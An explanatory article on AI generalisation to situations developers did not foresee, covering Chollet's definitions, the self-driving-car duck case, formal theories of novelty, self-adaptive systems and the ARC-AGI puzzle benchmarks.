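# How AI systems handle situations their developers did not anticipate

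## Two meanings of a new situation

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot show a system every situation it will later face. A driving system learns from recorded and simulated roads and then has to drive on real ones. A language model learns from a large body of text and then gets requests that nobody has typed before. Machine-learning researchers call the ability to handle situations that differ from the training examples *generalisation*. Some of these situations are new only to the machine, because its developers expected them and prepared for them with a hand-written rule or well-chosen training examples. Others are new to the developers too. The two cases can look identical from outside, where an observer sees only whether the system copes, but they support different conclusions about where the ability came from. Researchers have studied the second, harder case with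 mathematical theory, with tests whose tasks they hide from developers, and with games whose rules change partway through. For self-driving cars, there are also tests built from rare scenes, investigations of failures and fleet-wide statistics.

### New to whom?

In 2014 or earlier, a test car from Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, came upon an elderly woman in a motorised wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the street with a broom. *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) reports that the car stopped and would not go farther, and that a researcher had to take the wheel whenever a car shut down like this. WardsAuto carried a more flattering account from John Krafcik, the project's chief executive. He said that Google had no code for such a scene, yet the car "knew what to do", waited until the way was clear and drove on.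 Both accounts can be true if the car first stopped and moved off later.

The scene was new to the car and seems to have been new to the engineers too. Korosec (2016), in *Google at SXSW*, reported a talk in which Chris Urmson, the project's director, listed the duck among several odd encounters, most of which his team had not considered beforehand. Others included a group of people who crossed the road in imitation of the arcade game Frogger and a man who rolled onto a car's hood and ran away.

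But Urmson also explained that the cars had "anomaly detection". When the software could not interpret a scene, the car slowed and let the scene play out. Waymo's *Top 5 questions about self-driving cars* (2016) used the same duck to illustrate the policy of giving cars general abilities to detect unfamiliar objects, instead of teaching them very specific cases. The developers had expected strange things to turn up in the road and had decided in advance how the car should respond, even though they had not foreseen the duck.

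Whether the developers anticipated the scene therefore depends on how finely one describes it. They did not expect a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck, but they did expect that something the software could not identify would move in the road, and they had prepared a response. Much of the credit for the stop belongs to the people who prepared it. The car's software contributed by flagging this particular scene as odd and, by Krafcik's account, choosing a sensible moment to move off.

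### Chollet's two definitions

The clearest statement of the difference comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper by a Google researcher on how to compare the intelligence of machines and people. He starts from a loose definition of generalisation as "the ability to handle situations (or tasks) that differ from previously encountered situations". The trouble lies in "previously encountered", because the phrase leaves open who did the encountering. He splits it in two:

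- *System-centric generalisation* is the ability of a learning system to handle situations that it has not itself encountered before.
- *Developer-aware generalisation* is the ability of a system, whether or not it learns, to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before.

His example of the system-centric kind is an engineer who trains an image classifier and measures its generalisation by counting its errors on images outside the training set. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how performance on a sample carries over to new data, uses "generalisation error" in this sense.

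For the developer-aware kind, Chollet imagines an engineer who looks through a "development set" of N images and writes a classifier by hand as a fixed list of rules. He counts the classifier's errors only on images outside the development set, which are new to the engineer as well as the program. The program learns nothing, so judging novelty by its experience alone would make every image new, even those the engineer used to write the rules.

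The two measures also differ in that only developer-aware generalisation takes *priors* into account. A prior is knowledge put into a system, through its design or earlier training, before it is given a task. For example, the engineer with the learned classifier might have built it to treat a cat in the corner of a picture the same as a cat in the middle, so that it didn't have to learn to do so.

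Chollet remarks that the definitions coincide if the developer is counted as part of the system. An engineer and her program, taken together, have encountered the same N images whether she looked at them or the program did. A hand-written classifier is then a kind of learned classifier in which the engineer did the learning.

He writes that if an engineer studies an intelligence-test problem, works out the solution and writes it down as a program, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". He gives the example of ANALOGY, a program that a researcher named Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests.

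Whether a car stopped because of its own intelligence or its engineers' matters for predicting how it will handle the next odd scene, though a passenger might reasonably not care as long as it stopped. If the car copes with odd scenes only because its engineers thought of them, its competence is limited to roughly those scenes, and a long run of successes on them gives little information about how it will handle others.

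### Encountering and anticipating

Chollet's wording varies. His definition refers to situations that the developer has not "encountered", but elsewhere in the paper he writes of situations that a system's creators could not have foreseen, did not plan for, or could not have known in advance. These conditions are different, because a developer can foresee a situation without having encountered it, or encounter one without having planned for it.

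Developers can anticipate situations they have never encountered. Korosec reported that Google had a team whose job was to invent difficult scenes for its simulator, in which the software drove about three million miles a day. One scene, which might never happen on a real street, had people "snailing" across the road, dropping onto their bellies and moving like snails. In a more ordinary case, Fortune (2015) reported that residents of Austin, Texas, kept asking Google about the local deer, and the company said that it was ready for them and that its sensors could distinguish an animal from a mailbox even at night. On a very literal reading of "encountered", a car that coped with its first real snailing pedestrian might get credit for developer-aware generalisation, although its developers had prepared for that scene in simulation. Chollet cannot have intended this, because he meant the term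 to account for whatever knowledge developers put in.

Conversely, a developer can fail to expect situations that her own logs contain. By late 2014 Google's cars had covered 700,000 miles, and no engineer watches that many miles of recordings. In the nearest documented case, a modest one, Johnson said one of the project's most surprising lessons was that very cautious cars invite other drivers to push in. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team fixing problems found in road tests, said that if a car always yields, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day". Pushy drivers had presumably appeared in the recordings before anyone drew that lesson.

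A situation has *system-relative novelty* if it is absent from the system's own training or experience, whether or not the developers foresaw it. It has *developer-relative novelty* if it is new to the system and the developers have neither encountered nor foreseen it. Training may or may not cover a situation, and developers may or may not have foreseen it, which gives four cases.

| | Developers foresaw it | Developers did not foresee it |
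|---|---|---|
| **Training covers it** | Children in Halloween costumes | A local habit, such as flashing headlights to give way, that is in the recorded driving but that no engineer has noticed (an invented example) |
| **Training does not cover it** | Heavy snow, for a car whose makers excluded snow from its intended conditions (an invented example) | The woman chasing the duck |

The costume example comes from *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015). Google was teaching its prototypes to recognise children in unfamiliar outfits, and children helped it test the sensors and software. A particular costume may still be new to the car, but only as a variation on something its developers had worked on.

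Snow has system-relative novelty but not developer-relative novelty, because the car's makers know about snow and have chosen to leave it out. They record that choice in the car's *operational design domain*, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering body SAE, defines as the operating conditions for which its makers designed a driving system. These can include places, times of day, weather and types of road. Regulators have begun to require this description. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of draft United Nations rules by the law firm Sidley, lists geographic limits, speed limits, lighting and other road users among the things that manufacturers would have to set out. The UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First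 global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

Developers who leave snow out of a car's training can still prepare the car to respond safely to it. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when its intended conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by getting itself into what engineers call a minimum risk condition. A car that pulls over when snow starts to fall has handled something absent from its training by following a plan its developers made in advance.

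The headlight habit is an unusual case because a system that learns by imitating recorded drivers could pick it up and respond correctly without any engineer knowing that the habit existed. The developers would not have planned for the situation, but it would not be new to the system, so its success would not be evidence of generalisation. A system could acquire a bad habit in the same way. Clear examples of this kind are hard to find because once somebody notices the habit and writes it down, developers can prepare for it.

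Situations that developers foresee but do nothing about are also hard to place in the table. If an engineer thinks about ducks but doesn't act on the thought, the car is no better prepared for them. Chollet's mathematical version of developer-aware generalisation handles this by counting only what is in the system when training starts. That seems right for judging the system's ability, but it would be a poor rule for judging the developers after an accident, when it might matter a great deal that they saw the danger and ignored it.

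### Distributions and the long tail

Machine-learning papers usually describe novelty relative to the *training distribution*, the range and frequency of situations from which the training data came. A situation is *out-of-distribution* if it would be unlikely or impossible under that distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines a test as in-distribution when its examples come from a process indistinguishable from the one that produced the training examples, and as out-of-distribution otherwise.

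*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a small example. A model trains on a task whose input is the letter string A P P L. A test on the same string counts as in-distribution. A test on P A L P, which has the same letters in a new order, counts as compositional. A test on A P P Y counts as out-of-distribution because Y did not appear in the training inputs.

An input can be out-of-distribution even if developers foresaw it, because the term describes how the input relates to the system's data rather than to anyone's expectations. In the letter-string experiment, the Y was new to the model, but the experimenters had chosen it themselves. The out-of-distribution examples in the 2021 work include blurrier or noisier images and images from a malicious user, all of which a careful developer can list in advance.

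The duck belongs to what engineers call the *long tail*, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common. If, for example, there were 10,000 kinds of odd event and each happened once in 100 million miles, a fleet would run into one of them about every 10,000 miles. Lawrence Burns, a former General Motors executive who was advising Google, told Johnson, "Every mile is a chance to discover something unusual." An operational design domain offers limited protection because it restricts the driving conditions but cannot restrict everything that people do within them. A duck chase can take place in dry weather on a street that the car has driven a hundred times.

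### How far a system generalises

Besides asking whose experience counts, Chollet asks how far from that experience a system can go. He distinguishes four degrees.

Chollet's lowest level is no generalisation at all. His example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe by exhaustive iteration. The game has only a few thousand legal positions, so a computer can work through all of them and find the best reply to each. The program will then answer correctly on a board it has never faced in play. For Chollet, generalisation needs some uncertainty, something that neither the system nor its creator could know in advance, so this program does not generalise. The programmer has probably never looked at most of those boards, but she has anticipated them by enumeration, which is another way in which anticipating differs from encountering. Chollet also says that a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness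 does not generalise to a new list, since the proof already covers every list.

Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new data points from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after seeing a dense enough sample. For example, a classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally if it can tell the two apart in new photographs of the same sort. Chollet calls the uncertainty involved "known unknowns". In this example, the developers know that the next picture will show a cat or a dog, but not which.

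He illustrates the limits of this with a lookup table that answers each new input by finding the most similar stored input. The table can generalise a little, but more data doesn't improve that ability, which depends only on how the table measures similarity. With unlimited training data it could still master any video game, because the examples would leave so few gaps that some stored situation would always be close enough. In 2019 Chollet thought deep-learning models worked in much this way, but he allowed that methods derived from them might later do more.

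Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Such situations are "unknown unknowns", possibilities that nobody has listed. The duck was one, unlike the number of pedestrians at the next crossing, which is a known unknown. Chollet's examples of broad generalisation include a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, and a Level 5 car, the top grade on SAE's scale of driving automation.

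The definition of Level 5 driving shows why Chollet put it here. A Level 5 system has an unlimited operational design domain, according to iTeh's *Road Vehicles*, a summary of an international standard. Its developers therefore can't work through a closed list of conditions, as the tic-tac-toe programmer could. Chollet also thinks a dense sample of situations is not a practical substitute for such a list. He cites work in which 30 million training situations were too few for a deep-learning model to learn to drive by plain supervised training. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached this degree.

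The line between local and broad generalization is less clear for the robotaxis that companies run today, which keep to a limited domain. Their developers have restricted the places and weather the cars drive in, but not the events they may encounter, so these cars also need some of what Chollet means by flexibility or, failing that, the ability to stop reliably. Whether stopping counts as "handling" a situation depends on the scoring. A car that stops for every unfamiliar object will do well on a test that counts collisions and badly on one that counts completed trips.

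Extreme generalisation, the highest degree, covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet thought in 2019 that only living things had it. He adds that humans qualify under both of his definitions, because they adapt quickly to things they have not personally met and cope today with situations that no human met during the species' evolution. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the developer.

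### Why an ordinary held-out test is not enough

The usual way to test a trained model is to collect examples, set some aside at random before training, and score the model on those. Each held-out example is new to the model, but it presents a kind of situation the developers anticipated. They chose the source of the examples and the labels, know the task, and can design the model around all of this. So the test measures how the model handles system-relative novelty, and only the mildest kind, since the held-out examples come from the training distribution.

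The theory behind such tests has the same limit. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) points out that theoretical guarantees of generalisation depend on training and deployment data being drawn independently from the same distribution, and that systems may fail catastrophically when that condition is not met.

If a fleet has recorded the duck scene once, a random split puts it in either the training set or the test set. In the test set, it is one scene among a very large number, so the average score barely changes whether or not the model handles it correctly. If the fleet has never recorded such a scene, no split of the data will contain one.

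Adding more tasks does not solve this problem. Chollet objects that developers know the tasks in a multi-task benchmark beforehand and can prepare their systems for them. He makes a similar complaint about CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, which test game-playing systems on levels they have not seen. The new levels come from a known distribution, and developers have the program that generates them, so they can produce as many practice levels as they like.

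Other writers have drawn a distinction similar to his. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) contrasts generalisation to new samples from the same distribution with "novelty-based generalization", which requires problems that the system has never seen "in training or development". The phrase "or development" means that the definition takes account of the developers as well as the system. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) leaves the developers out, defining generalisation only in terms of the system's own prior experience or training.

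With large language models, the most common case may well be a situation that developers did not anticipate but that the training data covered. The training text is too large for anyone to read, so developers cannot list what it covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a task can be unfamiliar to a user, or absent from the stated aims of training, and still closely resemble material that the model met in pretraining, the broad first stage of its training. The model might then succeed without generalising, even though nobody had foreseen the task. Chollet called for test tasks unknown to both the system and its developers. Hiding the tasks keeps developers from preparing for them one by one, but it does not establish that a hidden task is unlike everything in the training data. The competitions paper says that no test item should be too similar to anything the model or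 system already knew, but it does not define "similar" or "too close".

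## Formal definitions and what can be proved

Deciding whether a test item is too similar to something a system already knows requires a measure of how far apart two situations are. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, built a general scheme around such measures after finding that researchers on anomaly detection and related problems used the word "novelty" inconsistently. They begin with three awkward cases. In one, the world changes visibly but the change doesn't affect the task. In another, the change matters but the system can't perceive it. In the third, the world stays the same but a sensor error produces a strange input.

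### World, observation and agent

The scheme describes an *agent*, which can be any system that receives observations and responds to them, such as a car or an image classifier. It has three spaces:

- The *world space* contains the states that the world can be in, or as much of them as the task requires.
- The *observation space* contains what reaches the agent. A *perceptual operator* turns each world state into an observation, usually losing a good deal on the way. It includes the sensors and any processing that happens before the agent receives the data.
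- The *agent space* contains the agent's internal states, which may include some reserved for "this is novel".

There is also a record, E, of every world state the agent has experienced so far. E lies outside the agent and is not its memory. If a car once passed a horse and stored nothing about it, the car's E still includes the horse.

A *dissimilarity function* takes two states and returns a number, zero or higher, for how different they are with respect to the task. The world and the observations each have their own function and their own threshold, δ. A state w is a *world novelty* if

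min D_world(e, w) > δ_world, taking the minimum over every e in E.

This means that even the closest earlier state is too different from w. An *observation novelty* meets the same condition with D_obs and δ_obs, where D_obs compares only what gets through the perceptual operator. *Agent novelty* occurs when the agent can't match its observation to any familiar internal state, or assigns it to a state reserved for novelty. If a car mistakes a fallen branch for a shadow, there is no agent novelty, even if the branch is new.

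The last element is *regret*, which is how much more loss the agent's action causes than the best action would. World regret uses the best action given all the facts, so only an observer with those facts can compute it. Observation regret uses the best action given only the observations. Boult and colleagues point out that nobody can know the risk of something unknown beforehand, so people score regret after the event.

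They call a world novelty *managed* if it causes almost no regret, and *imperceptible* if it is not an observation novelty. A novelty is a *nuisance novelty* if its world regret and observation regret differ significantly.

### A strange bus and a patch of ice

Suppose a driving system encounters a bus painted in colours that are new to it, and later black ice that looks like wet asphalt. The numbers below are invented. Both dissimilarity thresholds are 0.5, and a regret under 0.1 counts as negligible.

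| | Bus in strange colours | Black ice |
|---|---|---|
| **World dissimilarity** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Observed dissimilarity** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **World regret** | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| **Observation regret** | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Type** | World and observation novelty, managed | Imperceptible nuisance novelty |

The bus is highly novel, but that hardly matters if the car treats it as a bus. The ice looks ordinary to the car, which then skids. Observation regret is low here because even the best possible driver, given only those images, would have driven as if on a wet road. The failure therefore comes more from the sensors than from the driving software, and responsibility lies more with whoever chose those sensors.

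Novelty can also be a nuisance when it matters little to the task but still causes errors. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a stain that a transcription system keeps mistaking for a letter. The stain has little bearing on what the page says, but it raises the system's error rate. The paper's example of managed novelty is a text in a new language that uses a familiar alphabet, which barely affects the transcription of characters.

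The bus counts as novel only because the dissimilarity function gave weight to colour. An engineer could reasonably choose a function that ignores colour, and the same bus would score zero. Boult and colleagues accept that any task has infinitely many theories of novelty, one for each choice of spaces and functions. They also warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task, since novel states may affect it in unpredictable ways. In the handwriting work, the image labels determine what is new in the world. The observation threshold is set by the system's design and its training and validation data, so the developers' choices influence what the system can register as new.

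Boult and colleagues tried the definitions on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, but not the strength of gravity, the pole's length or the force of its own push. They ran a near-optimal controller, which could not adapt, in worlds where its built-in values for these unobserved quantities were wrong. They measured dissimilarity by the error in the controller's predictions of what would happen next.

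The prediction error grew as the true force of the push moved away from the assumed one, and also with an unexpected sideways force on the cart. But only the sideways force reduced performance as expected. The controller did just as well after reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or the force of the push, which surprised the experimenters. It succeeded without learning anything about the changed world because the best push was usually the same as before. A good score after a change is therefore weak evidence of adaptation unless the change would have hurt a system that did not adapt. CartPole is a toy problem, and the experimenters chose which quantities to change.

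### Novelty relative to a known set

*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) simplified the framework by replacing its three different spaces with one general kind, a space of possible states with a measure of dissimilarity and a record of past observations. A modeller can use as many spaces of this kind as the problem needs and connect them with functions.

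Novelty depends on a *known set*. An *indicator function* returns 1 if an event is in the set at a given time and 0 if it is not, and an event that gets 0 is novel. The known set may be a predictor's or an evaluator's record, so the same event can be novel relative to one and familiar to the other. The same notation can also describe a second set for the developers. A situation has developer-relative novelty at time t if it is outside both the system's and the developers' known sets at t.

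The 2025 paper also covers how a predictor can discover that none of its explanations is right. As an invented example, suppose a predictor has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 70%, but the coin actually lands heads 90% of the time. If the predictor updates by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, then after 1,000 tosses and 900 heads it will be almost certain of the 70% hypothesis. That hypothesis is wrong, but it fits the tosses better than the other one.

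The remedy is to check the winning hypothesis against the data as well as against its rival. A 70% coin should give about 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of roughly 14, so 900 heads rules it out. In the general procedure, which Prijatelj and colleagues call *probable exhaustive falsification*, the predictor rejects every hypothesis it has, at a chosen level of certainty, and concludes that the source is something unknown.

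They prove that the number of observations this takes has a finite average, under strong conditions. The set of hypotheses must be finite, and each hypothesis must have a finite description. The observations must come from a *stationary ergodic* process, meaning that its statistics don't drift over time and one long run is enough to reveal them. The calculation is also done from the viewpoint of an evaluator who knows the true process. The predictor has to estimate that process from observed frequencies, and needs a warm-up period before the estimate is useful.

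These conditions suit a lasting change, such as a damaged sensor that distorts every image in the same way. They suit a duck chase poorly, since the car observes it only once and briefly. The theory also covers only recognizing novelty. Prijatelj and colleagues leave learning a new hypothesis to later work, so their predictor can detect that its coin is strange but cannot add "90%" to its list.

### How developers' knowledge enters Chollet's formula

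Regret measures how badly a system did, but not how much credit it deserves for doing well. Chollet tried to capture that credit in a formula, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced.

He measures information by *algorithmic complexity*. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given r as input. If r contains all the information in s, H(s | r) is close to zero.

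Chollet separates the system that learns from the *skill program* it produces, as one might separate a training algorithm from the trained network. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that does well enough on the test. Let Train be the shortest one that does perfectly on the training situations, and let Start be the learning system as it was before training. He then defines four quantities:

- Generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | Train) / H(Sol)
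- Developer-aware generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | Train, Start) / H(Sol)
- Priors = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | Start)] / H(Sol)
- Experience = the reduction in what the system still lacks about Sol that each training step makes possible, summed over all steps and divided by H(Sol)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that a system still lacks after mastering the training situations. It is zero if the simplest program that fits the training situations also passes the test. (Chollet describes it in words as the share "explained by" the training solution, but his formula gives the unexplained share.)

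Chollet uses points on a line to show a case where generalization difficulty is not zero. A program is given two labeled points, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true), and the shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a program prepared for an uncertain future has to be longer than the shortest summary of the past, which leaves out that preparation.

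Leaving out the weights for the value of each task and the skill required, a system's score on a task is

developer-aware generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over the training sequences that lead the system to succeed, according to their probability. Sequences that end in failure add nothing.

Suppose two systems learn a task whose solution is 1,000 bits long, and both reach the same skill after taking in 300 relevant bits of experience. The developers of system A built in 500 relevant bits, and the developers of system B built in 100. That leaves 200 bits unexplained for A and 600 for B. As fractions of the solution's length, these amounts give A a score of 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25 and B a score of 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The developers' knowledge lowers the score in two ways, by reducing the difficulty in the numerator and by adding to the built-in knowledge in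 the denominator. If the developers had written the whole solution into A, the difficulty and the score would both be zero.

Whatever developers teach a system through their choice of training examples counts as experience rather than as a prior. It still lowers the score, but Chollet notes that a better curriculum raises the intelligence a system displays, so the system does get some credit for good teaching. What a language model learns in pretraining is a prior if the measurement starts after pretraining, and experience if it starts before.

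The formula is more useful as a list of things to find out than as a calculation. No program can compute algorithmic complexity for every string, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. Nobody has anything like the required numbers for a car and its engineers.

### What no learner can guarantee

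Chollet briefly mentions the *no-free-lunch theorem* to make the point that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about it. In a small version of the argument, a machine has to label four objects as safe or dangerous to drive over, and its training gives the correct labels for two. The other two labels could be any of four combinations. Whatever the machine answers, it gets both right under one combination, one right under two, and neither right under the last. On average across the four combinations, it gets half of these labels right, which is no better than tossing a coin.

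The theorem assumes that every combination carries equal weight and that only unseen objects count towards the score. The first assumption is plainly false of roads, where things that look alike tend to behave alike. So the theorem doesn't rule out a system that copes with nearly everything it will actually meet. But it means that success on unseen cases depends on some assumption that fits the world, which can come from the engineers, from earlier training or, in people, from evolution. Chollet regards innate human assumptions as the source of people's ability to learn rather than a limit on it.

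Such an assumption can be much broader than a list of situations. For example, "Solid objects continue to exist when something passes in front of them" applies to ducks, wheelchairs and brooms, although none of those words appear in it.

A system that can't handle a novel situation might still recognise it as novel and stop, but similar reasoning limits this ability too. Suppose engineers train a detector only on ordinary scenes and set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of them. It then accepts a region that contains the other 99%, and it misses every novel scene that falls inside that region, which could be all of them. Any detector that accepts some scenes has such a region, so none is guaranteed to catch every possible kind of novelty. This argument assumes that nothing is known about where novel scenes will fall. A detector may still work well on the kinds of novelty that occur on real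 streets, but claiming that it does requires an assumption about those kinds.

When novel and ordinary scenes can look the same, a detector cannot always tell them apart, even with full knowledge of both. Suppose 80% of wet asphalt images and 90% of black ice images are shiny, and the rest are dull (these figures are again invented). A detector that can use only shininess does best by flagging the shiny images, which catches 90% of the ice but raises false alarms on 80% of the wet road. No detector that works from one such image can widen this gap of ten percentage points. More images would help if they were independent, but a car approaching a patch of ice gets many pictures of the same patch. A road-temperature sensor would probably help more, because it changes the perceptual operator.

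If novel and ordinary scenes never look the same, a perfect detector exists, but the developers still have to find it from a finite sample. A detector that flags everything absent from the training data would flag almost every camera frame, since frames almost never repeat exactly. The developers therefore have to assume something about how far ordinary scenes can differ from the recorded ones, for instance that every ordinary scene lies within a certain distance of some training example. Prijatelj and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming instead that the familiar processes form a finite list.

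### Can a system adapt to what it was not built for?

An older and blunter objection is that a machine can only do what its makers prepared it to do. Researchers on *self-adaptive systems* have debated this for some time. These programs use a feedback loop to monitor themselves and their surroundings, analyse what has changed, and plan and carry out adjustments to keep meeting their goals.

Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, asked 51 people in the field whether they agreed with the objection that self-adapting systems "can deal only with anticipated changes". They handed out questionnaires at the field's 2019 conferences and at a seminar in January 2020, and invited further experts by email. Fifteen respondents agreed (29%) and 36 disagreed (71%).

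Those who agreed mainly argued that a system can't monitor a change nobody anticipated (nine comments) or can't adapt to changes it was not built for (six). In 23 comments, respondents who disagreed proposed ways to adapt to unanticipated changes, such as learning during operation or searching for new plans with genetic algorithms, which generate variations on existing plans and keep the better ones. Six said it depends on the kind, extent or frequency of the changes. One respondent wrote, "No system will adapt to anything anytime". Seven held that self-adaptive systems ought to be able to handle unanticipated changes as a matter of principle, though one of them doubted that the field had fully achieved this.

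The 71% reflects the opinions of people who work on making such systems adapt, so it would be surprising if most of them thought it impossible. The comments about principle also concern what these systems should do rather than what they can do. When asked about safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, 44 of the 51 respondents picked the difficulty of providing assurances as an open challenge. Many evidently believed that a system could adapt to the unanticipated, but not that anyone could yet guarantee the result.

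A system can often detect the effects of a change whose cause nobody listed, which weakens the monitoring objection. Respondents suggested watching for a drop in overall performance, or for a mismatch between the system's model and what it observes. A robot can notice that it no longer turns right without having a category for whatever jammed its wheel. However, its designers did anticipate the problem if it is described only as "something goes wrong with turning". The same difficulty arises with Google's duck, where the engineers had prepared for strange things in general but not for that one.

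The other objection is that any ability to adapt must have been built in. This is true of the learning mechanism, but a general mechanism doesn't need a list of the situations it will learn about. Dusparic and Cardozo (2021) take this view in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, arguing that learning is the key to handling unknown unknowns.

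Dusparic and Cardozo also describe what was missing. A system may lack the sensors or internal categories to represent what has changed. Existing methods could refine a category, going from "cold" to "−5 degrees", but could not detect that the weather had become relevant. Learning new behaviour from scratch during operation could harm performance, so they favour starting from the most similar stored behaviour, which requires a good measure of similarity. The system may also have to recognise that it can no longer reach its goal and find a substitute or ask a human.

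Boult and colleagues note that their CartPole controller could adapt by estimating gravity and the other quantities from what it observes. It could then handle values its designers never considered, but it would still be limited to the quantities they built in. They imagine an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. The controller has no quantity that stands for a pendulum, so even a very good estimate of gravity would not represent the blows. A more general learner, which fits whatever pattern it finds in the pole's movements, might learn to compensate after enough blows. It can drop the pole a thousand times in simulation while it learns, but a car on a public road can't fail that often.

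### Whoever writes a test has foreseen it

To test how a system handles situations that nobody anticipated, an examiner has to come up with some, and in doing so she anticipates them. Writing a program to generate scenes at random helps only a little, because although she may not know which scene will come up, she has still fixed the range of possible scenes.

Boult and colleagues similarly argue that any theory that works by generating novelties must be incomplete, because a defined set of worlds and an enumerable set of changes to them form a closed world. Their own definitions provide a way to evaluate whether a given state is novel but no way to generate novel states, much as an equation can define a shape without giving a procedure for drawing it. This keeps the definition open-ended, but the examiner still needs a source of scenes.

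The difficulty goes away if a claim about novelty specifies which party the situation is new to. A hidden test needs to lie outside the known sets of the system and its developers, even though its author already knows it. The claim should also include a date, because known sets grow, and a scene that was new to every developer in March may be in all their simulators by June. For large systems, the claim should also specify which developers it covers, because the company that trained a general model and the company that fitted it into a car may know different things.

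Nobody designs most events on real roads, so they can be new to everyone when they happen. Once someone reports an event, it can test developer-relative novelty only for systems whose developers finished their work before they could have heard of it.

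## Tests made of tasks the developers have not seen

The most thorough attempt at a hidden test made of tasks that developers have not seen is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games designed by hand. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it on 25 March 2026. According to the foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players are given no instructions, rules or stated goals.

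Two tests came before it. Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 alongside his paper on measuring intelligence. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20%, and four years later OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take more steps of reasoning. The best competition entry that year scored 24%, while ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model it had verified. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.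 The Foundation believes that models had by then trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, and it designed the third test with that in mind.

### A game without instructions

The Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player takes one action, which can be one of up to five key presses, an undo, or a click on a cell. The available actions vary by game. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

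At launch, the prompt for AI systems began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise explained only how to reply, not what winning involved. In an invented game of this kind, a player might press a key and see a blue square move left, find that grey cells block it, and then notice that touching a yellow patch changes the square's shape. The player might eventually guess that the square must match the shape shown in a corner of the screen and then reach a gap that fits it.

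Each game has at least six levels. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. To make sure that no one could get far by luck, the designers tested the games with players that chose actions at random. They wanted such a player to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they allowed easier opening levels. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

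### Keeping the games new

The designers restricted the games to *core knowledge*, a term from developmental psychology for the basic understanding of the world that people have from very early in life. A game can rely on the facts that objects persist and block each other, that some shapes are symmetrical or lie inside others, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. It can't use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The restriction follows Chollet's advice to compare systems with similar priors, and it should prevent knowledge of subjects such as chess or French from giving an advantage.

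The Foundation sorted 135 games into three sets:

- The public set has 25 games, which anyone can play and study.
- The semi-private set has 55 games, which the Foundation uses to test commercial models. The models run on their providers' computers, so there is a small risk that the games leak.
- The fully private set has another 55 games, which the Foundation guards more tightly and uses for its prize competition.

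The Foundation made the private games out-of-distribution relative to the public set so that practice on the public games would not prepare a system for the private ones. The private games use a wider range of mechanics than the public games, with little overlap between the two sets. The games' names are secret, and outsiders know each game only by a four-character code, because a descriptive name might give away its goal.

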